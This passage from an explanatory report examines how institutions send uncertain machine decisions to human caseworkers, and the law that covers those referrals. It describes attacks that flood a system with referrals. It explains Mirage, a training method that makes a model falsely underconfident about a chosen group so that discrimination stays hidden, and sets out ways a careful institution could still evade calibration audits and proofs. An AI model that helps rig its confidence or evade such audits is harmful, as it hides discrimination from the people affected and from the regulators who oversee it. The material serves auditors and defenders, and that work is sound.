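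Lorenz and colleagues tried three existing defences. Two found nothing because they look for backdoors that push a model towards one particular wrong answer. The third removed inactive parts of the network. This raised the certifier's success rate on marked images to only 38%, compared with 91% on ordinary ones.

These attacks are expensive because the machine looks at every case first, and a human decision comes on top:

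average cost per case = machine cost + referral rate × human cost.

Suppose a machine decision costs 1 cent and a human decision costs 20 euros. At a referral rate of 1%, the average case costs 0.01 + 0.01 × 20 = 0.21 euros. If an attacker raises the rate to 50%, the average rises to 0.01 + 0.50 × 20 = 10.01 euros, almost 48 times as much.

Most offices would run out of staff time before they ran out of money. The example office's caseworkers can decide 2,000 cases a month and already receive 2,100. If someone submits 500 false applications a month designed to trigger a referral, the backlog reaches 600 cases in one month instead of six. As with an ordinary backlog, group B bears more of the delay, even if the attacker doesn't know the group exists.

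Lorenz and colleagues conclude that the fallback must be able to handle every case, not just the occasional hard one. Few offices can afford that. The example office would need five times its present staff for caseworkers to decide all 10,000 monthly applications. A more realistic plan is to decide in advance which cases can wait and to arrange for extra staff at short notice.

Lowering the threshold would shorten the queue, but it would also let through doubtful claims that the attacker may have wanted approved. Limiting how many applications one sender can submit is safer, although a charity that helps 200 people a month with their forms could look like an attacker. The office could register such advisers and give them a higher limit.

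Flooding also threatens AI agents. *ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) describes a system that checks the decisions of agents that schedule machine maintenance, and it treats forcing cases onto human planners as a separate goal of attackers.

### A model trained to be unsure about chosen people

A lender that openly refuses an unwelcome group risks a discrimination case. Rabanser, Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential Guardian*, describe a less visible method, in which the lender labels these applicants "uncertain" and sends them to a slow review with burdensome requirements. Some applicants give up, and the regulator sees fewer refusals.

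The example office could have a financial reason to do this. Suppose 500 recent arrivals are all entitled to the benefit, and the machine would approve 475 of them immediately. If the office makes the machine unsure about all 500, their cases go to caseworkers, which costs 25,000 euros. If the wait and the paperwork lead 25 of them to give up, the office saves 240,000 euros in benefits over a year.

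Rabanser and colleagues call their method Mirage. The institution first trains and calibrates an ordinary model. It then trains the model further, with the usual objective for most people but a different one for the chosen group. For that group, training pushes the model's probabilities towards a target distribution. If there are *C* possible answers, the target is

- correct answer: *ε* + (1 − *ε*)/*C*
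- each wrong answer: (1 − *ε*)/*C*.

The number *ε* is the bias towards the correct answer. For a yes/no decision with a bias of 0.2, the correct answer gets 0.2 + 0.8/2 = 60% and the wrong one 40%. The model still picks the correct answer, but 60% is below a threshold of 90%, so the case goes to a person.

The bias keeps the method hidden by preserving the model's accuracy. On a set of loan data, accuracy for the chosen group stayed at 94% with a bias of 0.2. With a bias of zero, both answers get a probability of 50% and the model has to guess. This cut the group's accuracy to 51%, which any audit of accuracy would detect.

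Rabanser and colleagues also prove that an institution can add a few components to an existing neural network that change its confidence only for people with chosen characteristics, such as an age between 20 and 25. They developed Mirage because this method is cumbersome in practice. But the method shows why it isn't enough to have evidence that the software ran correctly, since a rigged model can run correctly too.

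All of this was done on research datasets, and the paper does not report any institution that has done it. But an institution already has the model, the training data and a reason to refer people, which is everything it needs.

### Compare confidence with accuracy

Mirage leaves a trace, because the model is right far more often than its confidence suggests. Rabanser and colleagues look for this mismatch with the expected calibration error, a standard measure of how far confidence departs from accuracy. An auditor takes reference cases with known correct answers and

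1. sorts them into bins by confidence, for example 0.50 to 0.60, 0.60 to 0.70 and so on
2. finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin
3. averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the cases.

As a formula, it is the sum over all bins of

(cases in the bin ÷ all cases) × |accuracy − average confidence|.

The table shows the results for two sets of personal data and two sets of images.

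| Task | Targeted cases | Share of the data | Accuracy on them, before → after | Expected calibration error, before → after | Gap in the targeted bin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will a borrower repay? | Under 35, low credit score, home improvement loan | 2.2% | 93.6% → 93.7% | 0.009 → 0.029 | 0.11 |
| Does a person earn over $50,000? | Married, in a professional job | 8.4% | 76.3% → 76.3% | 0.011 → 0.023 | 0.09 |
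| How old is the person in a photo? | White men | 22.9% | 61.7% → 61.8% | 0.067 → 0.173 | 0.33 |
| What kind of thing is in a photo? | Willow trees | 1.0% | 92.0% → 92.2% | 0.066 → 0.182 | 0.58 |

The error rose every time, but an auditor still has to decide how much error to tolerate. Rabanser and colleagues suggest a realistic limit might be between 0.01 and 0.03. With a limit of 0.03, both rigged models for personal data would pass, and both honest image models would fail. A limit of 0.02 would sort the models for personal data correctly, but not the image models. An auditor should therefore set the limit for each kind of model after measuring the error of honest models of that kind.

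Expected calibration error is an average, so it can also hide poor calibration in a small group. Suppose 10% of the reference cases show 60% confidence and 95% accuracy, and the model is perfectly calibrated on the rest. The 0.35 gap adds only 0.10 × 0.35 = 0.035 to the expected calibration error. If the group makes up 5% of the cases, it adds 0.0175, which is within a limit of 0.03.

The willow result makes the average look more useful than it is. Changing the model's confidence on 1% of the images can move the expected calibration error by at most 0.02, but the error rose by 0.116, so the extra training must also have changed the model's confidence on other images. A more careful institution would avoid that, and the average would barely move.

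The proposed audit is stricter than a check on the average gap because it requires the gap in every bin to be within the limit. In the example with the 10% group, it would find a gap of 0.35 in the bin around 0.60. But other cases in the same bin can mask that gap. Suppose the bin contains 100 targeted people and 900 genuinely difficult cases, and the model gets 95 of the first group and 540 of the second right. Accuracy in the bin is then 63.5%, and the gap shrinks to 0.035 again.

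The remedy is to calculate the gap between confidence and accuracy for each group within each bin. This takes few cases if the tampering is crude. A well-calibrated model with 60% confidence would get about 15 of 25 cases right, and would get 24 or more right only about once in 20,000 tries. If an auditor finds that the model was right on 24 of 25 recent arrivals at that confidence, the office should explain why.

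The auditor should also note the direction of each gap, which the expected calibration error doesn't show. Mirage makes a model less confident than its accuracy justifies. The example office's original model was overconfident for group B, though nobody had tampered with it. Rabanser and colleagues stress that a failed audit is a reason to investigate and doesn't prove tampering, since models that nobody has tampered with can be poorly calibrated too.

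### Prove which model produced the scores

An institution that rigs its model could also lie to the auditor. It could invent confidence scores, or run an unrigged model during the audit and the rigged one on real applicants. The obvious safeguard is to give the auditor the model, but a company may refuse in order to protect its trade secrets.

Confidential Guardian, the check Rabanser and colleagues propose, uses a zero-knowledge proof instead. This is a cryptographic method by which one party convinces another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. It works as follows:

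1. The institution commits to a model, which is like locking it in a box that it can't open to swap the contents.
2. The auditor supplies reference cases with correct answers.
3. The institution runs the model on each case and proves that the scores came from the committed model.
4. The institution proves which bin each case falls into and whether every bin is within the limit.
5. The auditor learns only whether the model passed.

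Letting the institution supply the reference cases is cheaper, but the auditor then has to trust it not to leave out the people it has targeted.

The proof concerns the committed model, so the auditor also needs to know that the institution uses that model on real applicants. The auditor could pick 200 past decisions at random and ask for proof that the committed model produced their recorded scores.

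The proof runs quickly for a small model. On a laptop, it took 0.42 seconds per case for the loan model and 0.73 seconds for the income model. At that rate, checking the 200 past decisions with the loan model would take less than two minutes, and checking its full reference set of 9,000 cases would take about an hour. Images require far more time and data. Rabanser and colleagues estimated 333 seconds and 1.27 gigabytes of communication per photograph for the age model, so its 4,741 reference photographs would require 18 days and about 6 terabytes.

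Checking language models this way is also still slow. *zkComposer* (2026) measured an earlier proof system on a machine with 192 processor cores. The model took 0.095 seconds to respond, but the proof took 147.7 seconds, more than 1,500 times as long, and covered only 64 tokens (words or parts of words). An audit of 800 such responses would take about 33 hours. That might be acceptable once a year, but a benefits application can run to thousands of tokens.

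The institution bears almost all of the burden. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), producing a proof is the bottleneck, while checking one takes few resources. *Beyond Training* (2026) examined four AI vendors and found that none sells such proofs as a product, and that proofs for the largest models still take too many resources to produce.

A benefits office that scores applications with a small model could use the method now, but it may not need to, because a government auditor with the legal power to inspect the model can run the calibration check directly. The cryptography is most useful for private lenders and insurers that won't show their models to anyone.

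Proofs could one day cover how an institution trained its model as well as how the model runs. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* calls this a promising long-term safeguard because it would expose the special training objective itself. For now, proving training takes far more computation than proving individual scores.

### What a careful institution could still hide

The reference data needs to include the people the institution has targeted. As Rabanser and colleagues removed more of the targeted cases from their reference sets, the tampering became much harder to detect. Even with all of those cases removed, the models were still slightly underconfident, because the tampering had also lowered their confidence in predictions about people who resembled the targets, but this signal is too faint for an auditor to rely on.

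Coverage is difficult because the auditor doesn't know whom to look for. An institution might target young people with low credit scores who want a particular kind of loan, and a reference set balanced by age and sex could contain hardly any of them. It makes sense to start with the combinations of characteristics that have the highest referral rates, and to collect enough cases with known answers for each one.

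A dishonest institution can also make tampering harder to detect by lowering confidence less. With the loan data, raising the bias from 0.2 to 0.8 reduced the gap in the targeted bin from 0.11 to 0.04. Rabanser and colleagues point out that this makes the attack less useful, since the targets' confidence overlaps more with everyone else's. But an office with a high threshold doesn't need to lower confidence by much. At the example office, a score of 0.88 is low enough to send someone to a caseworker. If the model is right about 95% of these people, the gap is 0.07, and a group that makes up 10% of the reference data adds only 0.007 to the average. An auditor would need around 140 cases from the group to have a good chance of noticing the gap.

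Finally, an institution can change the routing rule without changing the model. If an office sends everyone from certain postcodes to a caseworker regardless of their score, calibration tests of the model will not detect it. The auditor should therefore sample referred cases and check that a low score was the reason for each referral.

### Uncertainty that comes from neglect

An institution can pass an honest, complete calibration audit and still keep its model's confidence low for a group, just by choosing not to collect the data that would raise it.

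Suppose the model is perfectly calibrated and, with access to a payroll database, would have a confidence of 0.96 for 500 people in a group and 0.64 for another 500. Without the database, it can't tell the two sets of people apart, so it gives all 1,000 a confidence of 0.80 and is correct for 800 of them.

| | With the database | Without the database |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.96 for 500 people, 0.64 for 500 | 0.80 for all 1,000 |
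| Right answers | 480 + 320 = 800 | 800 |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0 |
| Sent to a caseworker at a threshold of 0.90 | 500 | 1,000 |

Both versions are equally accurate and perfectly calibrated, but the one without the database refers twice as many people. No proof about the model can reveal the problem, because the model's uncertainty is real.

The same weakness appears in older research on risk scores. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) gives the example of a bank that ignores everything about an applicant except their postcode when estimating risk. Its scores can be perfectly calibrated even if it turns away reliable borrowers from poor areas, much as American lenders did through the illegal practice of redlining. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) made a similar argument, but noted that there was no evidence at the time that organisations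 had left out information on purpose.

Neglect is probably more common than sabotage, since it takes no skill and can happen by accident. When an institution gives reasons for leaving records out, as the Home Office did with its residence check, an outsider can't easily tell whether those reasons are sincere, but the person in the queue waits just as long either way.

An auditor can measure the effect of the missing data without having to prove anyone's intentions. The office could take 200 referred people from the group, ask their permission to look up the missing record, and run the model again with it. The developers may first have to retrain the model to use the record. If the model can then settle 100 of the 200 cases and gets nearly all of them right, the office is referring about half of these people because of a record it chose not to read. The office can then weigh the cost of connecting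 the database against the 50 euros it would save on each avoided caseworker decision and the month each of those people now spends waiting.

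## Apply the law on discrimination and human involvement

A routing rule that treats groups differently may still be lawful. Discrimination law applies whether a person or a machine makes the decision. But several data protection and AI laws apply only when no person is meaningfully involved, so an institution can try to avoid them by adding a reviewer who approves everything.

### Can a neutral threshold discriminate?

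Sargeant and colleagues answer this question under the UK's Equality Act 2010. In the arrangement they study, a person decides every case and sees the model's prediction only when the model is confident. At the example office, by contrast, the machine decides 79% of applications with nobody involved.

The paper measures uncertainty by entropy. For a yes/no prediction with probability *p*, entropy is

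−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

Entropy is 1 when *p* is 0.50 and 0 when *p* is 0 or 1. It is about 0.47 when *p* is 0.90, so withholding predictions with entropy above that level is the same as using a confidence threshold of 0.90.

Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic, such as race, sex or disability. Good motives are no defence, and the institution can't justify it except in a few special cases. Sargeant and colleagues think an uncertainty threshold is unlikely to count as direct discrimination. UK courts have generally required a proxy to match the characteristic exactly, as pregnancy does with sex. Uncertainty doesn't match in this way, because a model's uncertainty about someone can come from missing data, conflicting facts or a poor fit. The question is still open, because other scholars argue that an algorithm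 can discriminate directly if someone would have had a different result but for the characteristic.

A rule that refers cases to humans by category is riskier. A benefits office that sent every applicant of one nationality to a caseworker would be treating them differently because of their nationality. So would an institution that secretly lowered its model's confidence for applicants of that nationality.

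Indirect discrimination is the more likely claim against a threshold. It has three steps:

1. The institution applies a neutral rule to everyone.
2. The rule puts people who share a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage.
3. The institution can't show that the rule is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim.

A confidence threshold is a neutral rule. The example office's groups aren't enough for the second step, because they are based on the length of someone's record, which isn't a protected characteristic. Age is a protected characteristic for adults, so suppose 1,000 applicants are adults under 25 and 800 of them have short records.

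| | Under 25 | 25 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Long records | 200 | 7,800 |
| Short records | 800 | 1,200 |
| Sent to a caseworker | 390 | 1,710 |
| Referral rate | 39% | 19% |

In the example office, young adults are twice as likely to go to a caseworker. Sargeant and colleagues argue that such a difference is itself a disadvantage, because people on the human route wait longer and depend more on which official they get. The office could reply that its caseworkers make fewer mistakes than the machine. It is hard to predict how a court would weigh a longer wait against a better decision, since Sargeant and colleagues know of no earlier legal analysis of rules like this.

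In the third step, the institution has to justify the rule. Reducing wrongful decisions is a legitimate aim, but the threshold must serve that aim and be reasonably necessary for it. The example office can show that its original threshold raised the number of correct decisions in group B. But choosing the same number of cases at random would have produced even more, and a claimant's lawyer could use that to argue that the threshold wasn't necessary.

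Institutions also have to consider less discriminatory alternatives. Sargeant and colleagues suggest recalibrating the model, using different thresholds for different groups, or showing the uncertain prediction with a warning. They also say a discrimination claim is stronger if the disparity comes from poor calibration that the institution could have corrected. This is sensible where a model is less confident about a group than it should be. At the example office, the original model is more confident about the group than it should be, so recalibrating it would make the referral gap larger.

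Public bodies in the UK have a further duty to investigate. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police because the force hadn't taken reasonable steps to find out whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex, even though nobody had proved that it was. Sargeant and colleagues think a public body probably fails in this duty if it buys a model without asking the supplier how well calibrated the model is within each group. Private lenders have no equivalent duty, so they don't have to justify anything until someone brings a claim.

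### Would separate thresholds be lawful?

Sargeant and colleagues list separate thresholds for different groups among the alternatives but don't examine whether they would be lawful. Such thresholds may well be unlawful if the groups are defined by a protected characteristic.

Suppose an office sets a threshold of 0.80 for women and 0.90 for men. A man who scores 0.85 would wait 30 days, but a woman with the same score wouldn't. He could claim direct discrimination, and the office couldn't defend itself by showing that the rule narrowed a gap between the sexes.

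The Equality Act has some exceptions. An institution can justify direct discrimination by age, and it can treat disabled people more favourably than others. It can also take proportionate "positive action" to help a group overcome a disadvantage. A lower confidence threshold might qualify, but that would be a novel argument, and an office should get legal advice before relying on it.

Setting different thresholds for long and short records is safer than setting them by sex or ethnicity. Nobody's sex or ethnicity then determines whether their case goes to a human, so a claimant would have to show indirect discrimination, which the office can try to justify with evidence about accuracy. Recalibrating scores by sex raises the same problem, because a man and a woman with identical forms get different scores. Recalibrating by record length avoids this.

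### Show the prediction with a warning

Sargeant and colleagues prefer a design they call selective friction. The person deciding always sees the model's prediction, and a yellow flag marks uncertain predictions. They consider this easier to defend in court than withholding the prediction, because everyone goes through the same process and nobody discards information that might help.

The evidence that it leads to better decisions is weaker. The paper cites research in which explanations made people more likely to accept a model's answer, whether or not it was right. People also struggle to interpret information about uncertainty.

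In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a defendant's score from COMPAS, a tool that estimates the risk of reoffending, but required five written warnings to accompany it. Sargeant and colleagues doubt that such warnings make judges much more sceptical. Judges have little ability to evaluate the tool, and the score still influences them once they have seen it.

Warning staff that a prediction is uncertain can also do harm. Suppose a model predicts, with low confidence, that someone will repay a loan. A loan officer who sees the warning may refuse the loan out of caution or prejudice. If officers do this more often to one group, the warning hurts the people it was meant to protect. The paper cites a study by Angelova and colleagues as evidence that most lenders' overrides are no better than random or favour people who are already advantaged. But that study was about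 bail judges, so it is weaker evidence about lenders than the paper suggests.

Whether a warning helps depends on who is more accurate on the flagged cases. At the example office, the machine would be right on 74% of group B's referred cases, and caseworkers are right on 95%. If caseworkers who saw the prediction adopted it in one case out of ten, their accuracy would fall to about 93%, or 9 more mistakes for every 450 cases. If they were right only 60% of the time on their own, adopting the prediction that often would slightly raise their accuracy.

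The legal advantage also depends on having a person decide every case. The example office could show its caseworkers a flagged prediction on the 2,100 referred applications, but those applicants would still wait 30 days while the others got an instant answer. To put everyone through the same process, caseworkers would also have to decide the other 7,900 cases, which would cost 395,000 euros. The method suits a bank whose loan officers already decide every application better than an office that automates most of its decisions.

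Sargeant and colleagues call for experiments on whether flags lead people to override the model more often for some groups. Until someone runs them, an office that already assigns a person to every case could try flags on half its cases and compare the results for each group.

### Why a token reviewer pays

Suppose a law gives people the right to human review of a decision a machine made alone. If 5% of the 7,900 people whose applications the machine settles ask for a review, the example office's caseworkers have 395 more cases to handle, at a cost of 19,750 euros.

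The office could instead pay a clerk to click "confirm" on every automated decision. At six seconds each, 7,900 clicks take about 13 hours, which costs about 395 euros at 30 euros an hour. If this counts as human involvement, the office avoids 98% of the cost and applicants lose the right to a review. How well a law prevents this depends on how it defines real involvement and who has to prove it.

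### The European Union

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. An institution can make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. If the institution relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

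The article doesn't define human involvement. Under guidelines that EU data protection regulators endorsed in 2018, a reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. The GDPR also requires the institution to be able to show that it complies, but an applicant usually can't see how long anyone spent on the file.

In its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice closed a loophole in the rules on automated decisions. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated a score for someone whom a lender then refused a loan. The agency could say that it only supplied a number, and the lender could say that its own staff made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A recruitment company that sells scores to employers could be in the same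 position as SCHUFA.

The court set no figure for how much reliance on a score is too much. A lender that refuses nearly everyone with a low score clearly draws strongly on it, but one that approves 30% of those applicants might not. An institution can exploit this by recording other reasons alongside the score, even if those reasons rarely change the result.

The penalties can be large. Hennis (2026), in *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp*, reports that the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber 824,990,000 euros. Uber's software had temporarily blocked drivers for suspected fraud and permanently blocked some for low ratings. The authority found that the company had made fully automated decisions and hadn't told drivers about them. Uber is appealing, considers the fine disproportionate and says people are now involved in these decisions. The case began with a complaint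 involving 171 French drivers, whereas a single rejected job applicant would find it much harder to uncover how a company makes its decisions.

### The United Kingdom

The UK used to have the same Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D, and the new safeguards have been in force since February 2026. Automated decisions are now generally allowed. The main remaining restriction is on significant decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity.

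If a significant decision has "no meaningful human involvement", the institution must tell the person about it and let them make their case, get human intervention and contest the result. Article 22A requires anyone judging whether the involvement was meaningful to consider how far the decision relied on profiling. It doesn't set a minimum review time or list what a reviewer must read. Under Article 22D, the government can further define meaningful human involvement in regulations.

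British institutions have less reason than before to add a token reviewer, because they can now automate most decisions without one. But if a reviewer's involvement counts as meaningful, the institution is still exempt from the safeguards for automated decisions. The person affected by the decision also loses the right to an explanation of the logic involved, because that right now applies only to decisions covered by those safeguards.

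Sargeant and colleagues point out that their preferred design, which shows a person the prediction and a yellow flag, could be misused in this way. The process looks like informed review even if the person always agrees. Withholding uncertain predictions has a similar weakness, because staff may approve all the confident ones without checking. Decisions made like this are automated in substance, even though a person's name is on them.

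The paper recommends logging the model's uncertainty, whether the system flagged or withheld the prediction, and whether and why the reviewer agreed. Requiring reasons is probably the best of these safeguards, but it works only if someone reads the reasons, because a reviewer can paste the same comment, such as "agree with assessment", into hundreds of files.

Adding a reviewer can also create legal risk. If the reviewer overrides the software more harshly for one ethnic group, the institution may escape the data protection safeguards but face a discrimination claim.

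### Colorado

By contrast, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, applies even when a person makes the final decision, as long as software "materially influences" it. That means the software's output was more than a trivial factor and affected the result, for instance by ranking people or limiting the choice. The Act covers decisions on jobs, loans, housing, insurance, education, health care and public benefits, with exemptions for some sectors.

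Under the Act, if the result is bad for the person, the company has 30 days to explain the software's role. The person can then ask for meaningful human review, which the company must provide "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have the training and authority to change the decision, consider the available primary evidence and understand the main factors behind the output. The reviewer must not "default to the system output".

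The state attorney general adopted detailed rules in November 2026. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a recruiting newsletter, quotes the key provision. If software produces a score, rank or recommendation about someone, and the employer reviews it before or during the decision, the rules presume that it mattered. The employer can rebut this with evidence that the decision-maker

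- independently reviewed substantial information other than the output
- had enough time, authority and expertise to do so
- sometimes reached a different conclusion from the software.

The rules give the example of a hiring manager who reads work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees their AI scores. The presumption applies, but the manager can probably rebut it with evidence of the review. A manager who hires the top name on the list without looking at anything else can't rebut it.

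Shifting the burden of proof makes a token reviewer much less useful to an employer, because the employer then needs records of real review. But an employer can fake some of those records. It could tell recruiters to reject one in twenty recommended candidates regardless of merit, and to keep each file open for four minutes. A recruiter's disagreement with the AI is better evidence if the recruiter gave a reason at the time and the reason refers to something in the file.

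According to Staney, the rules also require a company to confirm a request for the later review within 10 days and finish the review within 45, and AI may not assist. Ogletree Deakins, a law firm, reports that an August draft also required an independent reviewer who, whenever feasible, was neither the original decision-maker nor that person's subordinate. This is a sensible precaution even where the law doesn't require it, because most people are reluctant to admit that they approved a decision without reading it.

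Enforcement may be limited. Only the attorney general can enforce the Act, and companies usually get 60 days to correct a violation first. The Colorado General Assembly gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work needs 0.4 of a full-time employee. A court order has also paused enforcement until two weeks after a judge rules on a challenge by the AI company xAI.

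The Act is less ambitious than the law it replaced, which would have required companies to take steps to prevent algorithmic discrimination (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). Someone who thinks a score is biased must now rely mostly on the state's ordinary discrimination law, which the Act leaves in place.

### California

New California rules take effect on the same day, but they cover only software that a business uses to make a significant decision without human involvement. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) sets out the test for human involvement. The reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

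This test is clearer than the UK's, but a business that passes it escapes the rules. In Colorado, even if a manager reads every CV, the employer still has to overcome the presumption if the manager also sees a score.

### New York City

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, covers software that substantially assists or replaces an employer's judgement in hiring or promotion. An employer that uses such software must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates, but the law doesn't require human review.

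The audit compares how often the tool selects people from each sex and ethnic group. If it selects 20% of men and 15% of women, the women's impact ratio is 15 ÷ 20, or 0.75. The law doesn't set a minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool.

The city's rules define "substantially assist or replace" narrowly. A tool meets the definition only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other single criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives the score 50% of the weight and a recruiter's impression the other 50% can argue that the law doesn't apply.

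The employer also makes this judgement itself, at least until someone investigates. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for the required documents from 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, since some may not have used such software and others may have decided their use was outside the definition. A job applicant can't tell which explanation applies. The law would be easier to enforce if employers that claim to be exempt had to publish their reason.

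### Is the referral itself a decision?

All these laws focus on the approval or refusal. But at the example office, the machine alone also decides who waits 30 days for a caseworker. Someone who loses a month's income by waiting could argue that making them wait was itself an automated decision with a significant effect, even if a caseworker later handles the case well. The SCHUFA judgment supports that argument a little, because it concerned an automated step before the final decision.

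The argument is harder to make in Colorado. The Colorado General Assembly exempted "administrative routing" and "customer service triage" if they don't materially influence things like eligibility or access. The Act's definition of an adverse outcome covers refusals and restrictions on access but mentions delay only in connection with prices and other terms. So someone who waits a month and then gets the benefit may have no rights under the Act.

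An institution could claim this exemption by describing almost any threshold as a way to manage its workload, much as the Home Office described its visa streaming tool. Comparing cases just above and just below the threshold can test that claim. A jump in approval rates at the threshold would suggest that the rule does more than sort cases into queues.

### A recruiter who approves in seconds

Suppose an employer receives 300 applications. Software scores and ranks them, recommending 30 for interview and 270 for rejection. A recruiter has full authority to change the list. She looks at the names and scores, opens no CVs, and confirms all 300 recommendations in ten minutes, an average of two seconds each.

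| Law | Likely result | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| UK Equality Act | The employer must justify the ranking if it disadvantages a protected group, whatever the recruiter did | Evidence that the ranking picks suitable people and that no fairer method would do |
| EU Article 22 | An automated decision, unlawful unless an exception applies | A recruiter who considers the relevant evidence and can change the result |
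| UK Articles 22A to 22D | An automated decision, usually lawful if the employer provides the safeguards | Meaningful involvement, which the Act leaves vague |
| Colorado | Covered, and the employer can't rebut the presumption | Evidence of a real, independent review |
| California | Covered, if the business is large enough | A recruiter who understands the score and analyses other information |
| New York City | Covered, because the score was the only factor | Another criterion with at least as much weight |

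The recruiter's authority to change the list doesn't help the employer much under any of these laws, because she considered only the scores.

Now suppose the employer tells her to spend four minutes on the CV of each recommended candidate. That takes two hours, and her work looks careful in the log. But she still rejects each of the other 270 people after two seconds. An employer or regulator who checks only the successful candidates' files would find a real review, but the rejected candidates, who have the most reason to complain, didn't get one.

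Reading the 270 rejected CVs as well would take 18 hours. A quicker option is to read a random 30 of them, along with those just below the cutoff. This would help the employer find bad rejections. But no human would have decided the other rejections, so the employer would still have to give those people whatever notices and reviews the law requires.

### What employers and agencies object to

At 40 dollars an hour, those 18 hours cost 720 dollars. An employer that fills 1,000 such vacancies a year would spend 720,000 dollars on reading the CVs of people the software rejected, an expense it may have bought the software to avoid.

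Crenshaw (2026) wrote *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation. He complains that Colorado published no estimate of compliance costs and asks for at least 12 months between the final rules and the first obligations. The request is reasonable because the state adopted its rules only six weeks before the Act takes effect.

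He also argues that the presumption penalises accuracy. In the October draft, it applied when the final decision matched the software's output, so a careful reviewer who agreed with good software would trigger it. He is right that agreement on one case means little. If a recruiter is right 95% of the time, the software is right 90% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree on about 86% of yes/no decisions. But over 200 decisions a careful recruiter should disagree with the software about 28 times, so one who never disagrees is almost certainly not reviewing the cases.

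Some of the exemptions that businesses requested would have reopened the loophole. CCIA (2026), a trade group for technology companies, wanted the rules to presume that general-purpose AI tools fall outside the Act if a person keeps full authority over the decision. That presumption would apply even when a recruiter just clicks through 300 names, because the recruiter still has full authority. Crenshaw wanted to exempt tools that apply fixed cutoffs set by people, arguing that these tools exercise no discretion. That could exempt a rule that sends everyone with less than a year of records to a caseworker, even though it can disadvantage young people and recent arrivals.

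His objection to disclosing scores is stronger. The October draft treated a person's final score as personal data that the company must hand over on request. He warns that people could use these scores to work out how a model operates, which is also a good reason for a benefits office to withhold exact confidence scores.

At public agencies, reviews can also delay other cases. The 395 reviews at the example office would take its ten caseworkers about four working days, and they already have a backlog. If the reviews have a legal deadline and first decisions don't, the office will probably do the reviews first. Everyone in the ordinary queue then waits about four days longer, and 43% of them belong to group B. The office can avoid this by paying 19,750 euros for extra caseworker time. A tight budget may not excuse it from doing so, because the Court of Appeal confirmed in *Heskett v Secretary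 of State for Justice* (2020) that saving money is not enough on its own to justify indirect discrimination.

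## Monitor referrals after launch

A fair and lawful routing rule can become unfair or unlawful after launch if the mix of applicants changes, advisers learn what triggers a referral, or a supplier updates the model. An office therefore has to keep repeating its checks, and it should decide beforehand which results would lead it to make changes.

### What to record and when to check it

From the first day, the office should log for every case:

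- the model's score and proposed decision, with the model version and threshold in use
- the reason for any referral, whether a low score, a category rule or a random check
- the dates on which the application arrived, a caseworker opened it, and the applicant got an answer and any money
- the documents the caseworker asked for, and the final decision with reasons
- any withdrawal, appeal or reversal.

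Data on age, sex, ethnicity and disability belong in a separate file that analysts can link to the log and caseworkers can't see. A schedule for the example office might look like this:

| How often | What to compare between groups | What should trigger a change |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly | The oldest open cases | Any case past the maximum wait |
| Monthly | Referral rates | A shift of more than 3 percentage points in group B, two months running |
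| Quarterly | Accuracy on both routes, from random checks | Lower accuracy above the threshold than below it in any group |
| Quarterly | Approvals and withdrawals just either side of the threshold | A jump too large to be chance |
| After any change to the model, threshold or form | All of these | Any of these |

The limit of 3 points comes from the size of the group. With 2,000 applicants a month, chance alone can move group B's referral rate by about that much from one month to the next. An office that makes 12 such comparisons a month will still get at least one false alarm in nearly half of all months. It should usually wait for a second bad month before changing the rule, unless people are losing money they are owed.

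### How Britain screens advance payments

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has published more about one such system than most institutions publish about theirs. People waiting for their first payment of Universal Credit, the UK's main working-age benefit, can ask for an advance, which they later repay. In the year to March 2025, DWP paid 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion.

Since May 2022, a machine learning model has screened the requests for fraud. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) describes the process:

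1. The model scores each request for the probability that it is fraudulent.
2. If the score is above a threshold, the system refers the request to a caseworker and pauses the payment.
3. The caseworker reviews the evidence and approves or declines the request.
4. DWP feeds the result back into the model's training data.

A high score leads to a referral, so the threshold works in the opposite direction from the example office's. A request with a low score goes through automatically unless another fraud control stops it, so software settles most of the favourable outcomes, although DWP says the model never decides a request.

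Caseworkers don't see the score, and DWP doesn't tell them that the model made the referral. The system also sends them a random selection of low-risk requests as controls. This is a better design than the Home Office's visa streaming tool, which put a colour on the file, but how well it works depends on the proportion of controls. If only 2 in every 100 referrals were controls, a caseworker could assume the model had flagged every case as high-risk and be right 98% of the time. DWP withholds the numbers, the model's design and most details of its data from its December 2025 transparency record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*.

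### Who gets referred

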